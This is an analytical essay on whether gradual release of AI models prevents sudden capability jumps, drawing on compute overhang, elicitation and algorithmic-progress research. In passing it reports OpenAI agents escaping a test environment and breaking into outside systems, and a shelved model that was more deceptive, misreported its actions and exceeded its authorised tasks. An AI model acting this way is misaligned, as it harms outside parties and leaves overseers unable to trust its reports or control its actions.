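# Can releasing AI models gradually prevent sudden jumps in capability caused by better algorithms?

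## The claim that gradual release prevents sudden jumps

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI models, so that the developer and the rest of society can learn from each before the next one arrives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice since 2023 as the best way to bring very powerful AI into the world. It argues that people find out what a system can do, and how others will abuse it, by using it. It also argues that frequent, modest releases keep powerful AI from arriving all at once, because they leave little unused capability that could appear suddenly.

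Critics dispute this claim, arguing that AI can improve abruptly for reasons unrelated to how often a company releases models or how large a step each release makes. Researchers may find a far more efficient way to train a model, a rival may reproduce an expensive capability for little money, or AI systems may begin to do the research that improves AI. In these cases, a jump would occur even if a company released its models in very small steps.

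### What OpenAI has claimed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for gradual release in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that OpenAI would deploy successively more powerful systems and gain real-world experience with them, since "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He said gradual change would give governments time to regulate, economies time to adapt, and people time to work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low. He also hoped it would leave fewer situations in which humanity gets only one try.

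Altman made the point about unused capability in a footnote, where he distinguished how soon AGI arrives (the "timeline") from how fast much stronger systems follow it (the "takeoff"). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. They expected shorter timelines to make agreement between developers easier and to leave "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is computing power that nobody yet uses for training but that someone could suddenly start using.

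The footnote is about when developers build powerful AI, while the body of the essay is about when they release it. A company could build powerful AI quickly without releasing it, so one claim could be true and the other false.

Altman wrote that an AGI good enough to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expected the last stages to go fast even if the transition began slowly. He thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase training compute.

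OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) relied more heavily on the idea of steady progress. The company wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that people who expect a single moment can only rehearse for it and will treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model, for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

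OpenAI's 2025 argument started from the premise that progress is steady and concluded that deployment helps. It did not show that deployment makes progress steady, and if progress turns out to be jumpy for technical reasons, the argument loses its premise. OpenAI conceded a little of this in the same statement, writing that lessons from earlier models or from other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It was then moving to reasoning models, a new kind that learns to work through long chains of steps before answering.

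The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of its own past. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, which was already iterative deployment. If Brundage is right, people who expected a sudden breakthrough and people who expected steady progress could both support staged release, so the theory of continuous progress is not needed to justify it.

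Altman still supports gradual release but has since become more cautious in his claims about it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but added that it was not the company's only safety strategy and that the behaviour of AI systems would become harder to predict. He defended it again at a conference in November 2026, after OpenAI's software agents had broken into outside companies and government systems. He described those incidents as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*.

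### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the claim that gradual release prevents sudden jumps has four premises:

1. Gradual change is safer than sudden change.
2. Sudden jumps come from unused capability that has accumulated.
3. Releasing models uses that capability up.
4. No other large source of jumps exists.

Critics mostly don't dispute that gradual change is safer. The fullest argument for why is in Hadshar and Lintz (2023), *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a charitable reconstruction of OpenAI's thinking posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. Neither worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the argument. They wrote that a sudden change could carry AI past the safety methods and laws in place at the time. Slow change lets researchers use one generation of models to help make the next one safe,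 which only works if the next one is not too far ahead. One drawback they noted is that more companies and states end up with powerful models in a slow transition.

Hadshar and Lintz would prefer a long timeline if a slow takeoff were guaranteed either way. The argument for building soon is that the overhang may be small now and grow later as chips improve and investment rises, and that a ban on large training runs would directly increase it. Building now would then mean fewer months before AGI but more during the transition. They thought the later months were more valuable because researchers would have strong systems to experiment on and governments would have something concrete to regulate. They also argued that if one company holds a model back, another may simply release a similar one later, and the public would then see a larger jump in capability.

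Their essay ends by listing the questions the case depends on, including how hard it is to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, whether anyone can slow development without building up an overhang, and how likely unavoidable discontinuities are in AI capabilities or the supply of compute. The most sympathetic outside version of the argument therefore leaves open the premise that jumps have no other source.

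Readers of Altman's essay noticed the same gap within days. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter did not see how short timelines would mean less overhang when developers could still spend much more on compute. The commenter suggested that the phrase would make sense if a few decisive algorithmic insights stood between present models and transformative ones, but that many people thought algorithms did not improve in such leaps. Another replied that Altman probably meant only that a ten-year delay would put enough computing power in everyone's hands, and was not talking about algorithms.

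A broader version of the argument also covers algorithms. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) presents it as a guess at OpenAI's reasoning. If researchers work hard now, they find the easy algorithmic improvements early, and compute becomes the bottleneck. Compute grows slowly, and people notice when a company buys a billion dollars' worth of machines. If researchers hold off, the easy improvements stay undiscovered until a moderately superhuman AI finds them all and suddenly becomes much more capable without anyone noticing.

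This answers the worry about algorithms better than anything in Altman's footnote, because it treats undiscovered methods as another store of unused capability. It also weakens the premise that releases use up these stores. Companies find methods through research and use up compute through training, and they can do both without releasing anything. Releases contribute indirectly, by bringing in revenue, investment and attention that help pay for more training, and also for more chips.

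### Training, release, and who has what

Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, its parameters. Release is the decision to let outsiders use the result, and it can come months later. In September 2026, Altman wrote that Astra, a model OpenAI had yet to launch, had "been done training for a while now", according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* (2026).

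AI capability exists at three levels at any given time. The internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has, released or not. The released frontier is the most capable model that outsiders can use. The lowest level consists of models that are cheap and widely available, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

A jump at one level need not be a jump at the others. If a new training method works unexpectedly well, the internal frontier can jump months before the public notices. If a company improves steadily in secret and then releases everything at once, the released frontier jumps even though the internal frontier did not. When the Chinese company DeepSeek offered reasoning ability at low cost in early 2025, the largest change was in what cheap models could do.

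The case for gradual release is good for the most capable released models, which release cadence affects most directly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a developer's ability to run a vast number of copies of a very capable new system is unlikely to cause a leap, though people sometimes expect it to. All software can be copied this way, and this seldom causes a leap because a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running everywhere. Copying can amplify an existing jump but is unlikely to create one. Regular releases maintain this condition for AI by keeping a slightly worse model running everywhere.

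Gradual release does not necessarily prevent sudden jumps in a company's internal models, and those models can affect outsiders before they are released. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* (2026) reports that in 2026 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

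### How to measure a jump

A "jump" means little without a trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) extrapolates the earlier rate of progress and counts how many years ahead of that trend an advance arrived.

Suppose the best model's score on a hypothetical test rises 10 points a year. The record is 100, and a year later a developer trains a model that scores 150. That is five years of progress in one year, so the model is four years ahead of the trend. If the developer keeps it private and releases models scoring 110, 120, 130, 140 and finally 150, one each year, the best released score shows no jump, even though the best internal score jumped four years ahead on the day training finished. The public sees steady progress as long as no rival releases a model that scores 150 and nobody at the company uses the private model in a way that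 affects outsiders.

AI Impacts applied the measure to 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to explosives. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of a century or more in 15. Nuclear weapons were among the most extreme, with a jump of roughly seven thousand years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the group looked for trends likely to contain them. It presents the figures as a loose upper limit.

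Neither of the two AI cases in the set showed a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. One was the drop in error rates from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the present wave of AI. The other was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, although AI Impacts identifies a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress. On this evidence, the group saw no convincing argument to expect a large discontinuity around AGI, but it called the question open.

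The AI Impacts study's measure of jumps has two limits when applied to language models. First, the result depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The Royal Navy's ship sizes show many jumps against a straight or exponential trend, but none larger than ten years of progress against a steeper, hyperbolic one. Second, ten years is a very high bar in a field where less than four years separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT. A two-year jump would hardly register in the study but could still overwhelm a company's safety tests.

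The measure also misses sustained acceleration. If AI systems improved AI research, and each step came a little faster than the last, no single step would count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts concedes that if growth became fast enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

### Early objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, read Altman's 2023 essay in draft and later made his comments public. He told Altman that continuous deployment would not really smooth out the sharp changes he expected, which he thought were more or less unrelated to it. He did not believe that deploying weak systems would spare humanity the problems it has only one chance to solve, and he suspected the policy was a rationalisation for work OpenAI enjoyed doing. Altman published the sentence about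 gradual transitions unchanged.

Soares said he was recording his disagreement there, not arguing for it, so his comments are weak evidence. They do show where he and Altman disagree. Soares endorsed Altman's passage about an AGI that speeds up its own progress, and thought a slower takeoff sounded nice in principle, but he rejected the idea that a release policy gives any control over the process.

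Alexander complained that OpenAI did not release models as gradually as it recommended. In his view, a developer that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to release GPT-4 within months. He also doubted that rushing gave a careful company a lead it could later use to work on safety, since rivals had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI's.

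In response to OpenAI's 2025 statement, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that abrupt changes had already happened. He named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases from OpenAI alone. The list was his impression and he did not compare the models with a trend line, so it does not establish jumps in the AI Impacts sense. He was concerned with something slightly different, a "phase change", where the precautions that suited the last model stop working or no longer match the threat. This could happen even with a model exactly on the trend line. He expected the most important phase changes to come later, when safety methods fail just as capabilities make the failure dangerous.

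He also disagreed with OpenAI about the effects of releases. He thought the launch of ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use and spending across the industry and turned OpenAI into a product company. Releases also give competitors something to reverse-engineer. If that is right, releasing models early puts some unused capability to use but also attracts the money and competitors that produce the next advance.

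Yet Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment at the time, given proper precautions. He saw its purpose as testing a belief about a model while the developer can still switch the model off, and he read the GPT-2 episode that way. He wrote that the practice can work very well, but only if the developer also uses it to judge when to stop. This requires the developer to notice trouble in one model before training the next and be willing to act on it, but it doesn't require progress to be smooth.

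OpenAI moved some way towards that condition in 2026. Altman said in September that the company had been slowing the models after Astra as needed for safety work. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* (2026) reports his explanation that older safety frameworks had concentrated on the risks of deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now prepared explicit safety cases before certain training runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities significantly. In the same statement, he said this was urgent because "the trajectory of progress has steepened," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* (2026).

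## What gradual release can smooth: unused compute and withheld ability

Capability can go unused in three ways, and releasing models affects each differently. Developers may have computing power they have not yet used for training, which release affects only indirectly, through money. A company may keep a trained model to itself, which depends almost entirely on its release decisions. A model that millions of people already use may have abilities that nobody has found. Release reveals these abilities but also makes them available to everyone.

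### Unused compute

A compute overhang builds up when training runs stop growing while chip production keeps growing. The first run after the halt can then be much larger than the last one before it. *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, gives two simplified models of what happens after a halt. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to that curve as soon as they can train again. In the other, progress restarts from where it stopped and continues at its old rate, so a one-year halt leaves it permanently a year behind.

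Suppose the compute used by the largest training run grows fivefold each year until every developer stops increasing it for one year. In the table, 1 is the compute used by the last run before the halt.

| Time since the halt began | No halt | Return to the old curve | Old rate resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year (halt ends) | 5 | 1, then 5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 25 | 25 | 5 |
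| 3 years | 125 | 125 | 25 |

If developers return to the old curve, the largest run becomes five times bigger almost at once, and 25 times bigger over the year after the halt. If growth instead resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, there is no jump. If developers make up half of the lost year, the jump is about 2.2 times, the square root of five.

Even if AI catches up fully after a halt, it only reaches the level it would have reached without one, so the jump cannot be larger than the progress the halt delayed. Short halts therefore matter little. At the same growth rate, a two-month halt allows a training run about 31 per cent larger than the last, while a five-year ban allows one more than 3,000 times larger.

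Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two models but doesn't know where. He suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If only a little weaker, progress depends mostly on compute, and developers could return to the curve quickly after a halt. If much weaker, progress also depends on methods and experience, which a halt delays too. He thinks experience helps somewhat, so a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations that make up training) would go better at a company that had done a run of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, investors, researchers and data, which feed further progress, and he sees this as another reason to doubt a full return to the curve.

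In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern elsewhere and answered "No". He went through several hundred graphs from the group's own case studies of technological jumps and from a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then a burst of growth back to the trend.

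The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record, starting two years of very rapid gains. Engineers had kept improving engines during and after the war, so the cause fits the theory. But the record never quite returned to its old trend, and the gains soon stopped. Because so little money goes into very fast cars, nobody had much reason to try a jet engine earlier.

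The graph for optical cables has a more convincing shape, with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid recovery. Heninger rightly rules it out as evidence about bans, because the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, and this one needed three at the same time. The case is still a warning about jumps in general, because performance stalled and then leapt for purely technical reasons, and no schedule for selling the cables would have prevented that.

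He offers some reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists temporarily halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talent. It also cuts demand for the input that is supposed to accumulate, which matters a good deal in AI because AI developers are among the largest buyers of the chips. He adds that advocates of nuclear power expect lighter regulation to bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, not to the lower levels they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

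Commenters on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong copy of the post, challenged Heninger. One proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as an example of overhang. Under the treaty, the great powers largely stopped building battleships between the wars while aircraft kept improving, and by the commenter's count the United States' carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it and found that the available tonnage figures seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. A different commenter offered AI itself as an example, since researchers have often beaten records soon after a hardware upgrade just by trying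 what the new machines allowed.

Heninger argues that we should not treat an overhang as the default outcome, and his search is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence that an overhang cannot happen because, as he notes, governments almost never ban something and then lift the ban in full. His explanations also fit a long legal ban better than a short halt by one company. When one developer stops training for a few weeks, investors do not abandon AI and chip factories keep running.

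Opponents of the overhang argument on LessWrong have gone further than Heninger. They argue that stopping large training runs would set back every input to progress, including chip research and production, algorithms, and the supply of new people. Some of these depend on one another in sequence, so developers could not recover the lost time just by spending more. They add that an overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if developers use it up within months. If using it up takes as long as ordinary progress would have taken, the researchers lose no time.

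A commenter who disagreed estimated how much the inputs would grow during a three-year pause. Three chip generations, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times the compute per dollar. Algorithms improving at least as fast would give another factor of 64, and a yearly doubling of budgets another 8, for a combined factor of about 32,000. The commenter assumed that a pause would stop only the largest training runs, whereas the opponents assume that it would slow nearly everything. The size of an overhang therefore depends heavily on what a pause covers. A ban on all AI research and chip development would create little overhang, while a cap on only the largest runs would create a great deal.

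A cap on compute could even lead to a jump larger than the progress it delayed. Researchers who cannot use more compute may look for far more efficient methods, and if those methods also work at large scale, lifting the cap would put AI ahead of the earlier trend. Stein-Perlman doubts this because companies already have every reason to look for such methods.

A company builds up a compute overhang when it stops training models, and continuing to release models does not slow the buildup. If it keeps training but stops releasing, no overhang builds up. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that if developers learn mainly from training, stopping deployment alone would not stop them from learning how to build stronger models.

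Revenue from releases pays for training and also for chips that serve customers. A company could switch those chips to training, although chips spread over many sites are hard to combine into one run. A successful product can therefore add to the compute overhang, and a larger overhang increases the effect of any new training method.

The chips used to train a model can also run many copies of it. One reader of Stein-Perlman's piece estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 processors to train and only about 8 to run, so the training cluster could run more than a thousand copies. The reader expected this number to grow, since a model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. If so, larger training runs use up spare compute but also increase the number of copies that developers can run on the training chips.

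### Withheld ability

Release most directly affects the gap between what a company has and what the public can use. A convenient scale for this gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Suppose a company's best model gains a steady 15 ECI points a year, and the company always releases its best model. Annual releases raise the best public score by 15 points at a time, releases every six months by 7.5, and releases every two months by 2.5.

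The total over a year is 15 points in every case. Smaller steps make it more likely that what people learned from the last model still applies to the next, but they also leave less time to study each model. If a company releases a model every two months, an outside team that needs four months to study one will finish when two newer models are already out.

Suppose the company with the two-month schedule keeps training but releases nothing for a year. When it resumes with its best model, the public score rises by 15 points in a day, as much as six ordinary steps, though nothing unusual has happened inside the company. If a rival has meanwhile released a model 11 points above the old public best, the rise is only 4 points. The public jump from withholding a model is therefore only as large as the company's lead over the best model already on the market.

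A jump in training is harder to deal with. If a new method adds 20 points at once, the next release on the two-month schedule will be 22.5 points above the last, unless the company deliberately releases weaker versions first. It could double its usual step to 5 points until its public models caught up with its internal one. With the internal model still gaining 15 points a year, that would take 16 months, and until then the company would have a stronger model than any that outsiders could test.

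OpenAI faced a small version of this choice in 2026. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to the flagship model introduced in *GPT-6 Astra*. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

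OpenAI gave safety reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes failed to describe its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off in training between making a model persistent enough to be useful and keeping it within the limits its user has set.

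These faults are a problem for the idea that small steps make each model safer than the last. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The next Astra was worse at staying within bounds. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, so the improvement on OpenAI's test had not carried over even to a different test of the same model.

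OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). About eleven weeks separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, which at 15 points a year comes to roughly 3 points. Releasing the shelved model in October would have split that into two steps of about 1.5. On these figures, holding it back made the largest step only about 1.5 points larger, which was well worth it to spare the public an agent that misreports its own actions. OpenAI's list of releases also includes cheaper models from the intervening weeks. One was GPT-6.1 Sol, released the day after the cancellation, which the company advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price.

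A model can cross an important capability threshold with only a small gain in benchmark score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had offered to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to the Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

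OpenAI's work in mathematics shows a wider gap between its internal and released models. On 8 September it published a proof, produced by an unreleased system, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the proof as the answer to a question about 90 years old, whether smooth fluid motion can break down. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance" of its internal model had encouraged it to try the problem. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours.

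A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results, again from an internal model. The company had published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, while the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents.

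If that is accurate, mathematicians received hundreds of results on one day from a model with a big change in mathematical ability, but OpenAI had not released the model, so they could not use it to find out where it fails. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-prompt claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others reproduce the results. "Step change" is also OpenAI's own phrase, and it has no agreed size.

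The Navier–Stokes case may look more sudden than it was. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompts only after it heard about their work. The two experts had got a long way with tools that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered, so the internal model's advantage was at least partly speed.

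Publishing results without releasing the model gives society some of the benefits of a release. Stein-Perlman expected that developers could get most of the benefit for safety research by sharing models with safety researchers, without wide deployment. He thought that preparing society mostly required wide deployment, although alarming demonstrations could also help. The manuscripts were a demonstration of this kind.

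### Undiscovered ability

When training ends, a developer does not know everything a model can do. Elicitation means drawing out abilities a trained model already has, by prompting it differently, giving it tools, or training it a little further. After release, a very large number of people do this, for purposes the developer's own testers would not think of.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case. A user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, which often improves its answers to hard problems. Each step becomes part of the text the model works from next, so the model can spend more computation on the problem and build on partial results. The technique doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model already had the ability, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out.

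Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, has pointed out that several people independently found the trick within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. People inside OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. It did not spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick did not yet work very well. Others recall that it stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, for a few years, and that developers started training their models to write out steps once it became widely known.

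This history both supports and weakens OpenAI's case. Users found the ability quickly, and wider access would probably have spread it sooner. But besides drawing out an ability that models already had, the discovery gave developers something new to train for, and so contributed to the next advance.

The reserve can be large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements that people had made to models after the main training. They sorted them into five types:

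- giving the model tools;
- better prompting;
- scaffolding, which means software that organises the model's work;
- choosing the best of several answers;
- generating new data for further training.

The improvements helped with different tasks, so the researchers converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would have raised performance as much. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Some of the improvements involve fine-tuning, or light further training, which typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

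At the growth rate in the earlier example, a fivefold gain equals a year's growth in the size of training runs, and a twentyfold gain equals nearly two years' growth. If the original training cost $100 million, someone could get the fivefold gain by fine-tuning for under $1 million. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. A gain on one benchmark does not put a model a year ahead at everything, and gains do not simply add together. Even so, a released model can keep improving without a new release.

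The researchers worried that such improvements would be hard to govern because a wide range of people could make them. Anyone who reads about a new technique can use it that same week to improve any suitable model already in use. Gradual release helps because many users try each model before a stronger one arrives, which leaves fewer surprises to combine with the next model. But it cannot ensure that users find the important techniques early. A developer can find some abilities without releasing a model by giving outside testers early access, although a few dozen testers will not try as many things as millions of customers.

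Christiano made the strongest argument for using up this kind of reserve early. In 2023 he wrote about language-model agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he argued that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a modest extra investment could later produce a very large gain. He expected investment to rise sharply once agents became profitable, so he thought it would be better for the easy improvements to come while the underlying models were still weak.

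He roughly estimated that speeding AI up by one day now through better agents might slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He accepted estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers once AI systems were very powerful, and in many cases much more. If a later day is worth twice as much, regaining half a day exactly makes up for the day lost. Regaining 0.9 of a day is worth 1.8 of today's days, and regaining nothing is a net loss. The argument therefore depends on how much time is regained and how much more that time is worth, and nobody has measured either.

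Christiano therefore leaned slightly towards thinking that better agents were good for safety, partly because people could follow their steps, but he would not have sped up their development on purpose. He also thought the effect was weaker for more efficient models and for hardware. The effect must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day only brings the future a day closer.

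Christiano's critics replied that closing an overhang early helps only if somebody would have closed it anyway. If one neglected technique were all that separated present systems from AGI, finding it sooner would be a disaster, with no later slowdown to make up for it. They added that the early improvement must not attract extra investment or give researchers ideas they would otherwise have had later. Chain-of-thought prompting does give researchers such ideas, and impressive products usually attract investment. A defender of Christiano answered that nobody had called faster progress good in itself. The claim was that when useful work speeds up progress as a side effect, the speedup does less harm than it first appears to, because a later slowdown gives back part of the lost time.

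Another objection was that the early work might use up the wrong gains. Christiano expected agents to improve mainly through scaffolding, meaning prompts and software that divide a task into steps people can understand. A critic expected developers to train agents directly on long and complicated tasks instead, in which case early work on scaffolding would not have used up the gains from that training.

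Companies no longer neglect agents. OpenAI now sells its flagship models largely on their ability to use a computer and do long pieces of professional work. This supports Christiano's expectation that the money would arrive, and makes it more likely that someone would have found the easy improvements anyway. We still don't know how much time the early work gave back, because nobody can observe how fast agents would have improved if investment had started later, with stronger models to build on.

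## Efficiency gains: how fast algorithms improve, and how evenly

A developer can also train a better model on the chips it already has. Its researchers may find a network design that learns more from each calculation, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, or better text. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress. They happen before a company has anything to release, so they could cause jumps that gradual release cannot prevent.

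### Effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score last year, and a new model reaches the same score with 3 × 10²⁴. Training has become three times as efficient. The developer can use less compute to get the same performance, or it can use the full 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method and get a model that would have needed 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. The 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP is that model's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency relative to a base year.

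Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so the two contributions to its growth add up in logarithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and efficiency between twofold and sixfold. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (5 × 3), and algorithms account for log 3 ÷ log 15, or about 41 per cent, of the growth. If efficiency doubles, the share is 30 per cent, and if it grows sixfold, 53 per cent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms in the same way and gets a deliberately cautious total of about tenfold a year.

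On this arithmetic, a developer that stopped adding compute would still triple its effective compute every year, but it would take about two and a half years to gain what it used to gain in one. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress a good deal without ending it. This conclusion depends heavily on efficiency continuing to improve at the same rate once compute stopped growing.

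### How fast

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement in image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI pointed out that such results depend heavily on the performance level chosen. If the level is easy to reach, old methods could have reached it with slightly more compute, so new methods look unimportant. If it is hard, old methods might have needed a nearly unlimited amount of compute, so new methods seem to explain all the progress.

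In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress across a range of performance levels. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that links a model's error to its size and the amount of text it learned from, and added a term that made each unit of size and text count for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under 3× a year, or about 22,000× over the whole period. The estimate covers pretraining only.

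Their formula assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate badly, and that the true growth rate was perhaps nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with benchmark scores. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, of which the Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version, and modelled capability as

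C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that shared one recipe, and found enough data for three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

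The weak point is k, which is based on 12 models. Estimates from three Llama generations are about 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The same paper estimates total frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, so on the central estimate better methods supplied a little over half of it.

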